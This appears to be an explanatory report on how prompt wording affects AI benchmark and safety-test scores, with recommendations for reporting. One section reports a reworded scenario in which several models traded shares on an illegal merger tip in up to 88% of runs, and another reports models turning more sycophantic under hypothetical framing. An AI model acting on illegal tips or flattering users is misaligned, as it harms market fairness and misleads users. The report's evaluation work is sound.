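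GPQA is hard, so models might be expected to change their answers when they are uncertain. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four closely related tasks. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that 316 of the prompts include an image and that Google keeps 432 private so that developers can't train on them.

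The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Under the strict measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts. The five models passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. This measure resembles the accuracy on all wordings that Faghih and colleagues used, but adds repeated attempts. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each of the 16 answers right, it would pass only 61% of families. The actual average is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain tasks.

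Kelly and colleagues' results show that models, even ones from late 2026, can have a single-try score near 100% and still fail repeatedly on simple tasks. The results don't isolate the effect of wording, because the four tasks in a family are variants and not necessarily paraphrases, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The questions also aren't a fair sample of easy ones, because a question could start a family only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts.

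The benchmark's intervals come from resampling whole families instead of single prompts. This is the right approach for any set of reworded questions, because four versions of one question carry less information than four separate questions. With 136 families, a strict score of 86% has a margin of error of about ±6 points.

### Official guidance and current practice

NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge in its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The notice requested comments by March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. In a companion publication on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST tested a regression method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method estimates how a model would do on questions like those in the benchmark, instead of only on the questions it contains, and how much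 the questions vary in difficulty. Messing describes the method as splitting the variance into differences between items and variation within them. An evaluator would have to run several prompts to add a separate term for wording.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July, but the interpretation of results is outside its scope.

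Benchmark developers rarely measure the error from wording. None of the ten benchmarks Messing surveyed separated out the variance due to prompts. Two of them, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, reported intervals for the sampling of items. Mizrahi and colleagues found that MMLU, BIG-bench and Stanford's HELM used a single instruction for each task, while LMentry averaged over three.

Laboratories have been less open in their own reports. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini seemed to use one instruction per task without publishing it. Those reports date from 2022 and 2023, and Messing's survey covers benchmarks rather than system cards, the documents that laboratories publish with new models, so neither establishes whether the system cards of 2026 disclose their prompts or report scores from several. Some independent testers disclose their prompts.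 Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* has a section for the text patterns that extract multiple-choice answers, its prompt templates and the prompt for the model that checks whether two answers match. Publishing a prompt lets others repeat the test, but it doesn't show how the score would change with another prompt.

### Rewording in safety tests

Safety tests often put a model in one detailed scenario instead of asking it thousands of questions. The sample may then be a single prompt, and running it many times can make the result seem more precise than it is.

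The research group Aithos, in *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, reworded a well-known scenario in which a model trades shares for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. They wrote 36 versions that changed names, punctuation or sentences but kept the dilemma, and ran each 300 times on seven models from 2024 and 2025. Claude-4-Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade on the tip in every version. For three of the other four models, the violation rate was 0% with some versions and as high as 70% to 88% with others.

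For Llama-3.3-70B, the name of the trading company was enough to change the result:

| Company name | Runs with illegal trading |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |

Random variation over 300 runs is at most about ±6 points, so chance can't explain a 45-point gap. If a model never breaks the rule in 300 runs, its violation rate with that wording is probably below 1%. But the same model might break the rule in most runs with another wording, as three of these models did. All four models that broke the rule did so more often with the original wording than they did on average with the reworded versions, so here the standard wording made them look worse.

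The evidence on honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is more limited. In a 2026 experiment, 14 models answered reworded versions of two honesty prompts and three sycophancy prompts. For nearly all the models, rewording changed sycophancy scores more than repeating the same prompt did. The honesty results were less clear. The only consistent pattern was that hypothetical framing made models more sycophantic, especially weaker ones. But "what would you say if..." is arguably a different request, so this pattern isn't clear evidence of prompt sensitivity. Five base prompts and four runs of each variation are also too few to establish how large the effects are.

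The judge can add as much error to a score as the prompt. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses LLM judges, Messing attributed 73% of the variance to the choice of judge and its interactions with other factors. Averaging over many scenario wordings would not remove that error if a single judge scored them all.

The average score across wordings matters less for a safety test than for a knowledge test, because a user who wants a model to break a rule can keep rewording the request. The violation rate under the worst reasonable wording is often more relevant. Evaluators should report it with the number of wordings they tried, since the worst result tends to get worse as that number grows.

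### What a report should state

A report of a few-shot score should contain enough for a reader to judge the error from wording:

- the full prompt, including the solved examples and their order, and the exact rule that turns a reply into a score
- the number of prompts, who or what wrote them, how the evaluator checked them, and whether the choice came before or after seeing any scores
- the average over prompts, the standard deviation between them, and an interval that includes prompt variance as well as item variance
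- a low quantile if users will write their own prompts, and a maximum only if the evaluator chose the prompt on separate items
- for a comparison of models, the difference under each prompt and how often the order changed
- the share of items that the model got right with every prompt

For the model in the first example, this could be as short as "70.0% on average over ten paraphrases of the instruction, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points between prompts and a 95% interval of 66.6% to 73.4%". An evaluator who can run only one prompt should give the interval for the items and state that it applies only to that wording.

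The average should include only prompts that keep the same task, benchmark content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method, as Messing's formula requires. Paraphrases of the instruction meet these conditions. Prompts with spelling errors need a separate average, because they test how well a model recovers damaged text. Adding solved examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning changes the test conditions, so those scores should also be reported separately.

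Changing "most" to "few" changes the question, and often its answer, so an evaluator should not average the two versions as if they were paraphrases. The largest GPT-3 in Michaelov and Bergen's test scored 97.5% after most-type quantifiers and 3.8% after few-type ones. The average, about 51%, looks like guessing and hides the model's bias toward the typical word. Treating the two results as prompt noise would also inflate the prompt variance, because the difference between them doesn't come from paraphrasing. The evaluator should therefore report a separate score for each quantifier, using an answer key written for that quantifier, and the share of pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. If there are several paraphrases of each version, the evaluator can report an average and interval for each set.
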